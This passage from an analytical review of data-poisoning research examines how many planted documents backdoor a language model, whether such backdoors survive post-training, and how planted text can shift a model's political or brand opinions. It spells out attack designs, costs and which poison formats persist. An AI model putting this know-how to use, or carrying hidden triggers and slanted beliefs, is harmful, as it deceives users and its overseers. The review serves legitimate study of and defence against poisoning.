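The strongest evidence against a constant count comes from *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built for studying memorisation. *Hubble* inserted passages, biographies and other text into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on each. Memorisation depended on how often the text appeared relative to the size of the corpus. A password that appeared once was memorised better by models trained on the smaller corpus.

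This tests dilution more cleanly than comparing small models trained on small corpora with large models trained on large ones, and it shows that dilution is real. That finding may still be compatible with the backdoor results. Any weakening after a single exposure shows up in the measurement, but a backdoor learned from 250 exposures to the same rule can weaken somewhat and still pass the threshold for success.

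*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) also suggests that rates matter. It reports that what a model learns jumps suddenly as the share of knowledge-rich text in the training mix changes, and that the threshold frequency for learning follows a power law in model size. A Chinchilla-optimal corpus grows in proportion to model size, so if the threshold fell in inverse proportion, the required number of poisoned documents would stay constant, as Souly and colleagues found. But if a developer enlarged the corpus without enlarging the model, the required number would rise in proportion to the corpus.

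### An illustration with numbers

A small model of learning and forgetting shows how a count can stay flat over one range and rise over another. The numbers in it are invented. Suppose each poisoned document adds one unit of strength and the backdoor works at 150 units. Clean text removes a steady percentage of the strength, so that 37% remains after τ tokens, which can be called the memory length. If the documents are evenly spaced through a corpus of D tokens, the attacker needs about

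n = 150 × x / (1 − e^(−x)), where x = D/τ

| Corpus (tokens) | Memory length of 100 billion tokens | Memory length of 1 trillion tokens | Memory length of 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 159 | 151 | 150 |
| 260 billion | 421 | 170 | 152 |
| 15 trillion | 22,500 | 2,250 | 290 |
| 33 trillion | 49,500 | 4,950 | 514 |

The number of poisoned documents needed barely changes with corpus size when the corpus is much shorter than the memory length, but grows in proportion to the corpus when it is much longer. In the second case, poisoned documents must make up a constant share of the corpus. The figure of 150 is meant for a backdoor that produces gibberish. For the credential-stealing backdoor that Pallakonda and colleagues studied, it would be nearer 1,000, which would make every figure in the table nearly seven times as high.

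The two longer memory lengths fit the finding that 250 documents were enough in 260 billion tokens. The shortest, 100 billion tokens, implies that 421 would be needed, but it would also fit if the 13-billion-parameter model learned about 2.6 times as much from each document as the smallest model did. The runs that changed only the corpus can't rule out the shortest length. With that length, the smallest model would need 155 documents in a corpus of 6 billion tokens and 169 in one of 24 billion, and testing 100, 250 and 500 documents could not detect that difference. The published results are therefore compatible with a requirement of anywhere from a few hundred to more than 20,000 documents in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

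Power-law forgetting, which has better support, gives results in between. If the effect of one poisoned document decays as t^−p, where t is the amount of clean text that follows it, the required count grows roughly as D^p. Increasing D from 260 billion to 15 trillion tokens would multiply the count by 1.5 if p is 0.1, by 3.4 if p is 0.3 and by 7.6 if p is 0.5.

### From 260 billion tokens to 15 trillion

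In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the 420,000 poisoned tokens from the gibberish experiment would make up about 0.0000028%. One poisoned document would appear every 60 billion tokens, compared with one per billion in the largest run so far. At Pythia's batch size, poisoned documents would be nearly 29,000 training steps apart. Souly and colleagues tracked the German backdoor through about 3,000 steps of clean text, roughly a tenth of that gap.

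Larger batches would mean fewer training steps between poisoned documents, which might slow forgetting. But each poisoned document would then be a smaller part of its batch and would move the weights less, so the net effect is hard to predict.

Commercial models also tend to get far more text per parameter. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would get about 214 tokens per parameter. Souly and colleagues tested at most 40, twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount, and reached that only with their two smaller models. If the count stayed flat partly because the models grew along with their corpora, it would start to rise at these higher ratios. Halder and colleagues also found that both constants in their formula for general damage drifted when they trained a 774-million-parameter model for longer, so a formula fitted to short runs may not hold for long ones.

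The order of the training data could matter too. Many developers now finish pretraining with a stage weighted towards high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how this stage affects poisoning. If it contained no poisoned documents, a backdoor learned earlier would have to survive it without reinforcement. In *Hubble*, models could forget inserted text once it stopped appearing in the training data.

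A developer who repeats high-scoring pages, as the Olmo 3 team did, would help the attacker by multiplying the model's exposures to any poisoned pages among them. Hu and colleagues expect large commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, because the attack's success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. But their largest model had 4 billion parameters, and they trained every size on the same corpus, so their trend doesn't account for the extra clean text that larger models usually train on.

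No backdoor experiment published in 2026 appears to exceed the 2025 study in model or corpus size, but a useful test could take less compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so training a 600-million-parameter model on 1.2 trillion tokens would take about a fifth as much as one of the 13-billion-parameter runs. Keeping the model small would also remove the help that a growing model gives the attack. In the illustration, that run would require about 160 poisoned documents with the longest memory length, 260 with the middle one and 1,800 with the shortest, a difference that even a coarse test would detect.

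## Does the poison survive the training that makes an assistant?

The 250-document test measured models straight from pretraining. The public uses models that have also gone through post-training, which might remove a backdoor, weaken it or leave it unchanged. Souly and colleagues describe the earlier evidence on this as inconclusive, and later results are still mixed. In some studies the poison survived every stage almost intact, while in others a few thousand clean examples nearly erased it.

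A backdoor might well survive this training, because fine-tuning examples, like clean web text, will rarely contain a trigger the developer doesn't know about.

Preference training has the same limitation. In a common version called direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model gets a prompt with a better and a worse answer, and training reduces

loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln(p_b / r_b) − ln(p_w / r_w) ] )

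Here p_b and p_w are the probabilities that the model gives to the better and the worse answer, and r_b and r_w are the probabilities from a frozen copy of the model made before this stage. β is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the better answer more strongly than the frozen copy does. The loss is computed only on prompts in the preference data, so if none of them triggers the planted behaviour, training doesn't directly discourage it. The frozen copy has the same backdoor, so comparing the model with it doesn't discourage the behaviour either.

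### Four attacks on a chatbot

Hubinger and colleagues found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that safety training mostly failed to remove backdoors, but they had planted those backdoors by fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues were the first to test whether poison added during pretraining survives the training that turns a model into a chatbot. They fine-tuned their poisoned models on helpful conversations and on safe answers to harmful requests, then applied DPO with data from the same sources. They called an attack persistent if it still had a measurable effect after both stages, compared with unpoisoned models that had gone through the same training.

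All the poisoned documents imitated chats between a user and an assistant. Chatbots use special markers to separate the two speakers, and an outsider can't know which markers a developer will choose. The team therefore used the formats of five existing chatbots, none of which matched the one used in post-training.

With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, or about 100 million tokens, three of the four attacks persisted through fine-tuning and DPO. The strongest was a backdoor that made models answer with gibberish on up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were indistinguishable from clean ones. Another backdoor made the model repeat the text in its prompt, which an attacker could use to steal a company's private instructions. In all but the smallest model, this backdoor extracted more text than a handwritten request extracted from a clean model.

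Belief manipulation, the only attack without a trigger, also persisted. The team drew up 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. The attacker always wanted the wrong answer in the factual comparisons. For each pair, the team generated 50 questions, put 40 into the poisoned chats with answers favouring the attacker's choice, and kept 10 for testing.

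At every size, the poisoned models preferred the attacker's answer more often than clean models did. Zhang and colleagues show the increases only as bars on a chart whose scale ends at 25 percentage points, so the largest increase was no more than about 25 points. A 20-point increase would mean that the model changed its preference in one comparison in five. For products, that would be substantial. The team picked the favoured brand at random, so a clean model should already prefer it about half the time, and the poison could change only the remaining comparisons.

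Poisoning these comparisons also took a lot of text. The 100 million tokens were spread over 100 comparisons, or a million each, which is more than twice the total in the 250 gibberish documents. With only 40 questions per comparison, the corpus must have repeated much the same short exchanges many times. The test questions were new but concerned the same pairs as the poison, so the measurements don't show whether a preference for one company's printers would spread to its other products, or how often it would appear in a freely written answer.

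The fourth attack, a backdoor meant to make models obey harmful requests, failed. In the first version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues wrote that safety fine-tuning had overwritten it. In the version published in 2025, they withdrew this explanation and reported that the models had never reliably learned the behaviour, even before safety training. The trigger did change the models' answers, but mostly by making them incoherent. This failure is therefore not evidence that post-training removes the effects of poisoning.

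The team also tested the gibberish backdoor at lower poisoning rates, down to 0.0001%. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001% was the lowest rate at which the backdoor clearly survived post-training. The 250 documents in the later study would have made up about 0.0004% of this corpus, which falls between the two lowest rates tested. The number of documents is also hard to compare, because the poisoned chats were much shorter than those documents. At 0.001%, the poison came to a million tokens, which was probably several thousand chats. No one has tested whether 250 documents can plant a gibberish backdoor that survives post-training.

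These models were also weaker than a commercial chatbot. Each had trained on about 5% of the text in a full run, and the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained version. Zhang and colleagues suggest that more training might have helped the models learn the backdoor for harmful requests, but the same amount of poison would then have made up a smaller share of the training text.

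*Train Once, Answer All* repeated the gibberish backdoor and also planted the prompt-stealing one at a rate of 0.1%. The prompt-stealing backdoor worked even in a model with 179 million parameters. But the tests used the raw model without safety tuning, and did not include belief manipulation or harmful requests. They confirm that models learn these two backdoors in pretraining, but don't show whether the backdoors survive safety tuning.

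### A backdoor in an agent

Hu and colleagues put their models through a longer process. They turned each poisoned model into an agent that works by typing commands into a computer. The clean post-training had three stages:

- fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, a mixture of command-line tasks, general questions and safe answers;
- DPO on 9,369 pairs of answers about safety;
- reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that a program could check.

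In the main experiments, 0.1% of the pretraining corpus, roughly 500,000 documents, was poisoned. The backdoor, which runs a harmful command, worked best when the team combined the file-path trigger with documents that described the planted behaviour in ordinary prose. The table shows the results after all three stages, averaged over three training runs.

| Model size (parameters) | Prompts with a success in 32 attempts | Success rate per attempt | Lowest and highest run, per attempt |
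|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 13.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% to 1.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 1.5% to 25.7% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 37.2% to 61.8% |

The 92.7% is the share of prompts that produced at least one success in 32 attempts. On a single attempt, the largest model ran the harmful command 50.9% of the time, which is still a serious compromise. The backdoor also worked much better on some prompts than on others. If every prompt had the same 50.9% chance, practically all of them would have produced a success within 32 attempts, yet about 7% never did.

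The results at each stage suggest that tests on raw models can miss a backdoor. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on an average of 30.2% of prompts, with individual runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. Fine-tuning on data with no poison raised the average to 92.0%, so the model must already have had the backdoor. Fine-tuning taught it the agent's conversation format, which the raw model did not yet know. The average was 91.3% after DPO and then 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

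The differences between model sizes were already present after fine-tuning, at 14.2%, 55.9% and 92.0%, and the later stages barely changed them. Larger models may retain a backdoor better, as Hu and colleagues suspect, or may have learned it better in the first place. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the raw models' scores are a poor measure of what they had learned.

The clean stages were short by commercial standards. DPO took less than half an hour, compared with two to four and a half days for pretraining, and reinforcement learning used only 200 tasks. The backdoor survived these stages, but this doesn't show that it would survive months of work by a large company, though a longer process would not necessarily contain anything more relevant to the trigger.

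### What happened with 2,500 documents

Hu and colleagues obtained 1.4% with 2,500 documents in a single training run, but that figure also counts one success in 32 attempts as a full success. The rate per attempt was 0.07%, or about 22 successes in 32,000 attempts.

The clean models never produced the command, which suggests that the poison caused the few successes. But those successes were too rare for an attacker to rely on.

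The trigger in this test was the rare string, which works much less well than file paths. The team did not try 2,500 documents with file paths in the largest model, the setup in which a small attack would have had its best chance. They tried the same number of documents and the same trigger in the two smaller models and found no successes after the final stage.

### Stated rules and imitated dialogues

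The form of the documents mattered even more than the trigger. As in the earlier study, some of the models trained on imitated dialogues in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Others trained on prose that stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact, as technical documentation would. With file paths as the trigger, the dialogues worked on 0.1% of single attempts in the largest model, and the prose on 50.9%. With 32 attempts, the dialogues worked on 3.2% of prompts and the prose on 92.7%.

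Hu and colleagues suggest that imitated dialogues teach the model a pattern of response, while prose teaches it something closer to a belief about what a situation calls for. Clean post-training can easily overwrite the pattern because it includes thousands of dialogues with different responses to similar requests. It shows the model how to use its tools but doesn't correct the belief, so the model can still act on that belief later. The belief also doesn't depend on a particular conversation format, whereas the imitated dialogues used formats that the finished agent never saw.

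The experiment doesn't establish this explanation. The raw models did not know the agent's format, so nobody can tell whether fine-tuning erased what they had learned from the dialogues or whether that learning never carried over to the new format. The prose documents also came in a wider range of styles, which may have helped.

Poison in imitated dialogues can also survive training. Zhang and colleagues used only imitated dialogues, in the wrong formats and at the same 0.1% rate, and their gibberish backdoor survived almost perfectly. Gibberish may survive more easily because any random string will do, while the agent has to reproduce one exact command in a suitable place.

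If the explanation is right, a propagandist trying to influence a model would do better to publish ordinary articles that assert a claim than to post fake chatbot transcripts, which a filter could recognise by their format. The articles would still have to compete with everything else in the corpus on the subject.

### When clean training does remove a backdoor

The German backdoor faded only slowly under further clean pretraining, but fine-tuning removed it quickly. As a stand-in for safety training, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers. The attack success rate fell to almost zero, whether or not the model had first trained on 52,000 general instructions. In GPT-3.5-turbo, which they had poisoned through fine-tuning, 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%, though not to zero.

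A developer could write examples like these without knowing the trigger, but would need to know or guess that the problem was unwanted German. Companies already expect models to comply with some harmful requests, so safety training routinely includes examples that correct this. Few developers would think to train a model out of an unexplained preference for one printer brand.

Preference training can also remove a backdoor if the data is relevant to the planted behaviour. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the poison was in fine-tuning examples meant to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Clean DPO then deactivated the backdoor in models of three sizes. Hu and colleagues used preference data from the same public collection of human judgments, but DPO had almost no effect on their agents. The results most likely differ because training a model to prefer harmless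 answers directly counteracts compliance with harmful requests, but has little to do with which command an agent types.

*Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports an intermediate case, an attack on the written reasoning that some models produce before answering. The poison was again in the fine-tuning data. DPO on 10,000 examples of correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning reduced the attack's success rate, but the rate stayed above 50%. The model's benchmark scores also fell, which suggests that the training disrupted useful reasoning as well as the planted reasoning.

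Clean training can even strengthen a backdoor. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning amplified a dormant backdoor from fine-tuning when the planted behaviour earned reward, but not at a lower poison rate.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement makes sense if post-training removes the behaviours it trains against and mostly leaves the rest. Training a model to answer German questions in English works against a planted switch to German, and training it to prefer harmless answers works against harmful compliance. General conversation and safety data did little against gibberish, stolen prompts or a harmful command, because they included almost no situations in which the planted behaviour would appear.

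The amount of poison also differed greatly. The prompt-stealing backdoor, the shifted beliefs and the effective agent backdoors each used about 100 million poisoned tokens. The gibberish backdoor survived with about a million, while the agent backdoor nearly vanished with 500,000. A heavily reinforced behaviour presumably takes more clean training to remove, so results at a 0.1% poisoning rate are weak evidence of what an attacker could do with a few hundred pages. The number of documents needed to plant a backdoor in a raw model is best treated as a minimum for the finished assistant, and complex behaviour may require thousands of times more.

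The stage at which the poison enters may also matter. In the experiments where clean training worked best, the poison came from fine-tuning or from a short burst during pretraining, while the persistent backdoors were reinforced throughout pretraining. Souly and colleagues think their backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo may have been easy to weaken because OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably changes only a small part of the model. No study has varied the stage while keeping the behaviour, the amount of poison and the later training the same, so the size of any effect is unknown.

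The gap looks wider than it is because the studies used different measures. Zhang and colleagues counted any measurable difference from a clean model as persistence, while Hu and colleagues emphasised success within 32 attempts. The backdoor from 2,500 documents persisted by the first standard, but not by the standard of an attacker who needs it to work on a given occasion.

None of these experiments tested whether a planted political opinion survives post-training. Training a model to give balanced answers on contested subjects would work against such a slant, at least on the subjects the training examples cover. It would probably do much less against a slant on a local election or an obscure border dispute, and the corpus would also contain less text to counter that slant.

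## How many documents does it take to shift a political opinion?

No published study appears to have counted how many documents in a pretraining corpus it takes to change a language model's political views. The nearest figure comes from *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, in which Waight, Yang and colleagues continued pretraining an existing 13-billion-parameter model on Chinese state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the team cautions that recently added documents are likely to influence a model more than earlier ones. An outsider's documents would instead be scattered through the whole corpus.

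The rest of the evidence is less direct and concerns two aims. An attacker might want to tilt a model's politics in general, so that it leans one way on taxation, migration and most other subjects. Or the attacker might want to slant only what the model says about one name or topic, such as a party leader.

Nobody seems to have tried to give a model a general political leaning by planting text in its pretraining data. The closest experiments planted false claims about vaccines or a preference for one company over another. These are much narrower than a political leaning, but the planted text had to work without a hidden trigger. Experiments that slanted a model's outputs about a single name needed far fewer examples, but their attackers could poison the fine-tuning data or control the training itself.

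### Planting a brand preference

Graf and colleagues pretrained five models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text with planted praise for one company over a rival. The pairs were Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna, one pair per training run. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the chosen company on grounds such as safety, cost or comfort. They used 40 as poison, repeated until they made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens, and kept 20 for testing.

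Like Zhang and colleagues, the team tested which of two opposed answers the model gave a higher probability. Here the two answers were identical except that the company names were swapped. A model with no preference would favor the attacker's company 50% of the time, and the clean raw models did so 52% to 55% of the time. The team then fine-tuned every model on clean chat and safety examples and tested it again. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added, averaged over the three pairs. The numbers of planted tokens are calculated from the size of each corpus.

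| Model size (parameters) | Planted tokens at 0.001% | Raw model, 0.001% | Fine-tuned, 0.001% | Raw model, 0.1% | Fine-tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 26,000 | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | 60,000 | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | 104,000 | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | 284,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 520,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

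At the lowest poisoning rate, one token in 100,000, the 1.3-billion-parameter model chose the favoured company in 63.7% of tests before fine-tuning, instead of 52.5%. Fine-tuning reduced this shift from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3.

### The same results by amount of text

Each corpus had about 40 tokens per parameter, so a fixed poisoning rate gave larger models more poisoned text. At a rate of 0.001%, the amount of poisoned text grew twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest. The experiment therefore did not test whether a constant number of documents is enough.

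The raw models shifted by noticeably different amounts at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, which suggests that the rate was not the only factor. The results can be rearranged to compare models that received similar amounts of poison at rates that differed tenfold.

| Smaller model | Planted tokens | Shift | Larger model | Planted tokens | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million, 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | 709 million, 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 |
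| 150 million, 0.01% | 600,000 | +16.0 | 1.3 billion, 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 |
| 65 million, 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 | 709 million, 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 |
| 150 million, 0.1% | 6.0 million | +20.1 | 1.3 billion, 0.01% | 5.2 million | +18.7 |

In three of the four rows, the two shifts are within two points of each other, although the larger model's corpus was about 9 to 11 times the size of the smaller model's. The amount of planted text seems to predict the shift better than its share of the corpus does, much as Souly and colleagues found for gibberish. But here too, the models with larger corpora were themselves larger, so they may have learned more from each comment. In the last two rows, the shift was also close to its maximum of about 20 points, where extra poison makes little difference.

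The shifts took well over 250 documents. If each text was around 50 tokens long, like the team's web comments, a shift of about ten points took 5,000 to 10,000 comments, with each of the 40 texts appearing 130 to 260 times. About 500 comments moved the smallest model by 3 points.

These companies were also fairly easy targets, because the clean models had almost no preference to overcome and web pages that directly compare Citroën with Renault are presumably much rarer than pages that argue about political parties.

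### What fine-tuning left

Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, even though the data was not designed to counter a brand preference. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept 4% and 14%.

In the fine-tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model, the shifts were 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points at the three poisoning rates, so a hundred times as much poison made no clear difference. With 20 test questions for each of three company pairs, a shift of 2.3 points is little more than one answer in 60. The experiment so far gives no usable estimate of how many documents it takes to shift a finished chatbot, even a small one. Adding more comments of the same kind would probably not have increased the shift.

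The format of the planted text mattered too. The figures above are for texts written as chats between a user and an assistant. Graf and colleagues also tried plain questions and answers with no labels. At the 0.1% rate, these shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 18.2 points before fine-tuning, nearly as much as the chats did, but the shift after fine-tuning was −0.3 points.

Fine-tuning may have weakened the preference, or the preference may never have carried over from the format of the poison to the chat format in which the team tested the fine-tuned models. The same two explanations are possible for the imitated dialogues that Hu and colleagues planted.

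The beliefs that Zhang and colleagues planted did survive post-training. The amount of poison doesn't explain the disagreement, since Zhang and colleagues used about a million tokens per comparison, which is within the range that Graf and colleagues tested on their largest model. Hu and colleagues also found a different trend with model size. Here, the larger models lost more of what they had learned from the poison. Ordinary chat data would rarely contradict a backdoor that runs a command, but it may well include balanced comparisons of products.

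### False claims about vaccines

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues tested a subject that the web covers heavily. They replaced a small part of the Pile with medical misinformation written by a language model. In one test, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with false articles about vaccines, and harmful content in the trained model's output increased by 4.8%. The 2,000 false articles cost $5 to generate, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks.

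Two thousand articles is few for a subject as widely discussed as vaccination, which counts against the idea that competing text always outweighs a planted claim. But the effect was small, and the brand-preference results suggest that fine-tuning might remove much of it. The web already has plenty of vaccine misinformation, so the articles may have strengthened something the model would have learned anyway. A propagandist who repeats a familiar party line would have the same advantage.

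The team estimated that a similar attack on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. The estimate assumes a fixed poison rate of 0.001%, so the number of articles grows with the corpus. At that rate, a corpus of 33 trillion tokens would need 660,000 articles. If the number of articles mattered rather than the rate, 2,000 would be enough for either corpus. No one has tested which of the two matters for false claims. The dollar figures cover only writing the articles, not publishing them or getting them into a training set.

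### Do models share the politics of their training data?

If documents shape a model's opinions, its politics should resemble those of its training data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared the two for three families of open models: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They sampled about 145,000 to 474,000 documents from each dataset and used language models to classify them. For each of eight policy issues, such as restricting migration or expanding social welfare, they calculated

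stance of the data = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. They then asked the models to respond to 239 statements from European voting-advice tools. They put each statement in 72 ways and sampled 30 answers to each, which gave a score from −1 for consistent opposition to 1 for consistent support.

The average correlation between the stances in the data and the models' stances was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. It was between 0.91 and 0.96 for Olmo 3, depending on the stage of training, and 0.88 for Falcon 2. Pythia's correlation of 0.66 could be due to chance, which the team attributes to the model's many invalid answers.

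This is what one would expect if training data shapes a model's politics, but it doesn't show how far additional documents would move a model. Ceron and colleagues say the relationship is "associative rather than causal". Each correlation uses only eight data points, one per issue. Correlation also doesn't measure the overall level of support. If a model became 0.2 points more favourable to every policy, its correlation with the data would not change.

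Another problem with tracing a model's views to its own corpus is that the pretraining datasets contain very similar positions, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them. A model would probably match a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. The pattern common to these models could come from their training data or from something else they share.

The study is more useful for estimating how much political text an attacker would be competing with. In the sample from Olmo 3's pretraining data, 3.84% of documents leaned left and 2.17% leaned right. At those rates, the 3.87 billion documents in the final mix would include around 230 million politically slanted ones, with about 65 million more leaning left than right. The true figures are somewhat lower because the sample excluded code and mathematics.

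If a model's general leaning depended on this balance, an attacker would need tens of millions of pages to even it out. Adding 250 pages would increase the slanted text by about one part in a million.

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets. Among about 145,000 of Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples, 3,289 leaned left and 523 leaned right, so adding fewer than 3,000 right-leaning examples would have balanced that sample. An attacker with access to this data would have far more influence per document, and most attempts to slant a model's outputs about one name have assumed such access.

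### Attaching a slant to one name

The idea predates ChatGPT. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, changed the training of language models so that their output took on a chosen tone whenever the input contained a trigger word. A second model judged the tone during training, and the system minimised

loss = α × T + (1 − α) × S + (1/c) × [α × T′ + (1 − α) × S′]

T is the error on the normal task, such as summarising an article, when the trigger is absent. T′ is the same error when the trigger is present, and including it keeps the slanted summaries accurate. S measures how far the output falls short of the desired tone when the trigger is present, and S′ penalises the slant when it is absent. The constants α and c set the balance between these goals.

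With "Bolshevik" as the trigger, the share of positive summaries rose from 41.2% to 65.3%. Without the trigger it stayed at about 40%, and the slanted summaries overlapped with human-written ones almost as much as before, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

To use this method, an attacker must either run the training or supply a model or dataset that a developer then builds on. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov contrasted it with training on a biased corpus, which requires a large amount of text that already expresses the desired view. Such text might not exist for a new politician or product, and they considered writing slanted examples by hand too laborious.

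In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) used language models to write the poisoned examples. ChatGPT wrote questions about Joe Biden, and another OpenAI model answered them under an instruction to be subtly negative. The researchers then removed the instruction and added the questions and answers to the fine-tuning data of Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model. They wanted Alpaca to answer as if every question about Biden included the instruction, which is why they call the attack virtual prompt injection.

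The clean model gave no negative answers to 200 test questions about Biden. With 26 poisoned examples among 52,000, 26% of the answers were negative. That share rose to 40% with 52 poisoned examples and 44.5% with 520. More examples did not raise it further, probably because some questions are hard to answer with a slant, such as which president Biden served under as vice president. The attack had little effect on answers about other, similar topics.

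The team repeated the test on the topics of OpenAI and abortion, and with positive slants. The table shows the results with 520 poisoned examples. The last column shows how often the model that wrote the poison gave slanted answers when explicitly told to.

| Topic and direction | Clean model | Poisoned model | Model that wrote the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden, negative | 0.0% | 44.5% | 44.0% |
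| OpenAI, negative | 6.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Abortion, negative | 10.0% | 32.0% | 34.0% |
| Joe Biden, positive | 82.5% | 93.0% | 98.0% |
| OpenAI, positive | 82.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Abortion, positive | 35.5% | 73.0% | 83.5% |

Yan and colleagues suggest that abortion was the hardest topic to slant negatively because the pretraining data contains so much discussion of it, while OpenAI was a fairly new subject. Another explanation is that the poison itself was probably milder, since the model that wrote it was negative about abortion only 34% of the time even when told to be (last column). The poisoned model came within two points of that figure. In the positive direction, responses about abortion moved by 37.5 points, far more than those about the other two topics, which started close to the ceiling. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a large amount of existing text protects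 a subject from poisoning.

An earlier paper from 2023, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, showed that 100 examples could make models misread other people's negative comments about James Bond as positive. It is sometimes cited for the same point, but it did not test the models' own view of him. Most of those examples had false labels, which a human checker could notice. With 100 correctly labelled examples, the models misread 55.6% of the negative texts, compared with 92.8% for the mislabelled ones. The attack worked even when the trigger was "this talentless actor", a plainly negative phrase, so fine-tuning can evidently override associations from pretraining with very little data.

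Newer studies have also needed few poisoned examples. Bowen and colleagues made models hostile to Biden with at most 100 poisoned examples among 5,000. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, targeted a group of users instead of a subject. They fine-tuned small Llama models on ordinary examples plus toxic, stereotyped replies to prompts in African American Vernacular English. With about 40 poisoned examples among 4,000, a 1-billion-parameter model's replies to prompts in that dialect became markedly more toxic, while its replies to the same prompts in standard American English changed comparatively little.

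*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) poisoned the feedback that users give on a model's answers, which some developers use for preference training. The attacker wanted the model to favour false but plausible headlines, such as one reporting a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index. The effect became statistically significant with 100 poisoned samples, and the strongest attack raised the model's agreement with the false claims from 34% to 80.7%. Of these attacks, this is the closest to something an outsider could do, since any user can rate an answer, but it works only if the developer trains on those ratings without noticing the pattern.

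### Why these numbers don't carry over to web pages

The fine-tuning results all assume that the attacker can add examples to data that Yan and colleagues acknowledge is "not easily accessible". They also found that, in most of their tests, they could defend against the attack by having ChatGPT rate every example for quality and removing the low-rated ones, which took out most of the poisoned examples.

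Even with access, the counts are lower partly because the conditions favour the attacker. Alpaca was trained on its data three times, so 52 poisoned examples produced 156 exposures. Those 52 examples were 0.1% of the dataset, and the same share of Olmo 3's pretraining mix would be nearly 4 million documents. A general set of 52,000 instructions probably contains little else about Biden, so almost nothing at that stage would have contradicted the planted answers. A pretraining corpus, by contrast, contains news reports, speeches, jokes and arguments about him from every side.

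### Well-covered and thinly covered subjects

Suppose, as a simplification, that a model's view depends on what share of the documents about a subject take one side. If the corpus already has C such documents, and a fraction f of them favour the attacker's side, then raising the fraction to g takes

P = C × (g − f) / (1 − g)

planted documents. The table starts from an even split and uses invented numbers of existing documents.

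| Subject | Existing documents | Planted documents to reach 60% | Planted documents to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate for a town council | 200 | 50 | 800 |
| Regional border dispute | 20,000 | 5,000 | 80,000 |
| Major national party | 20 million | 5 million | 80 million |

The number of poisoned documents required depends on how much text about the subject the corpus already contains, as it does for a trigger phrase that people use in ordinary writing. The number would grow with the corpus for a major party, but it might stay nearly constant for a council candidate, because collecting more of the web would add few documents about the candidate.

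Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, tested part of this assumption with facts. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters on text made up entirely of statements about 52 well-established facts, such as the capital of France. They wrote the statements in the style of news, forums, encyclopedias and other sources, and varied the share that were false.

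| False share of the added text | Answers that repeated the falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% to 9% |
| 50% | 27% to 33% |
| 90% or more | over 55%, and up to about 64% |

The true statements weakened the effect of the false ones, and that effect grew with the false share, as the simple model assumes. But the models' earlier training gave them only limited protection. That training text had presumably stated many times that Paris is the capital of France, yet when all the added text was false, the models' preferences visibly shifted after about 100,000 tokens. Spread over 52 facts, that is roughly 2,000 tokens each, little more than the length of one document in the gibberish experiment. The false text had the advantage of coming last, as the state media did in the experiment by Waight and colleagues, and of not being mixed with other text.

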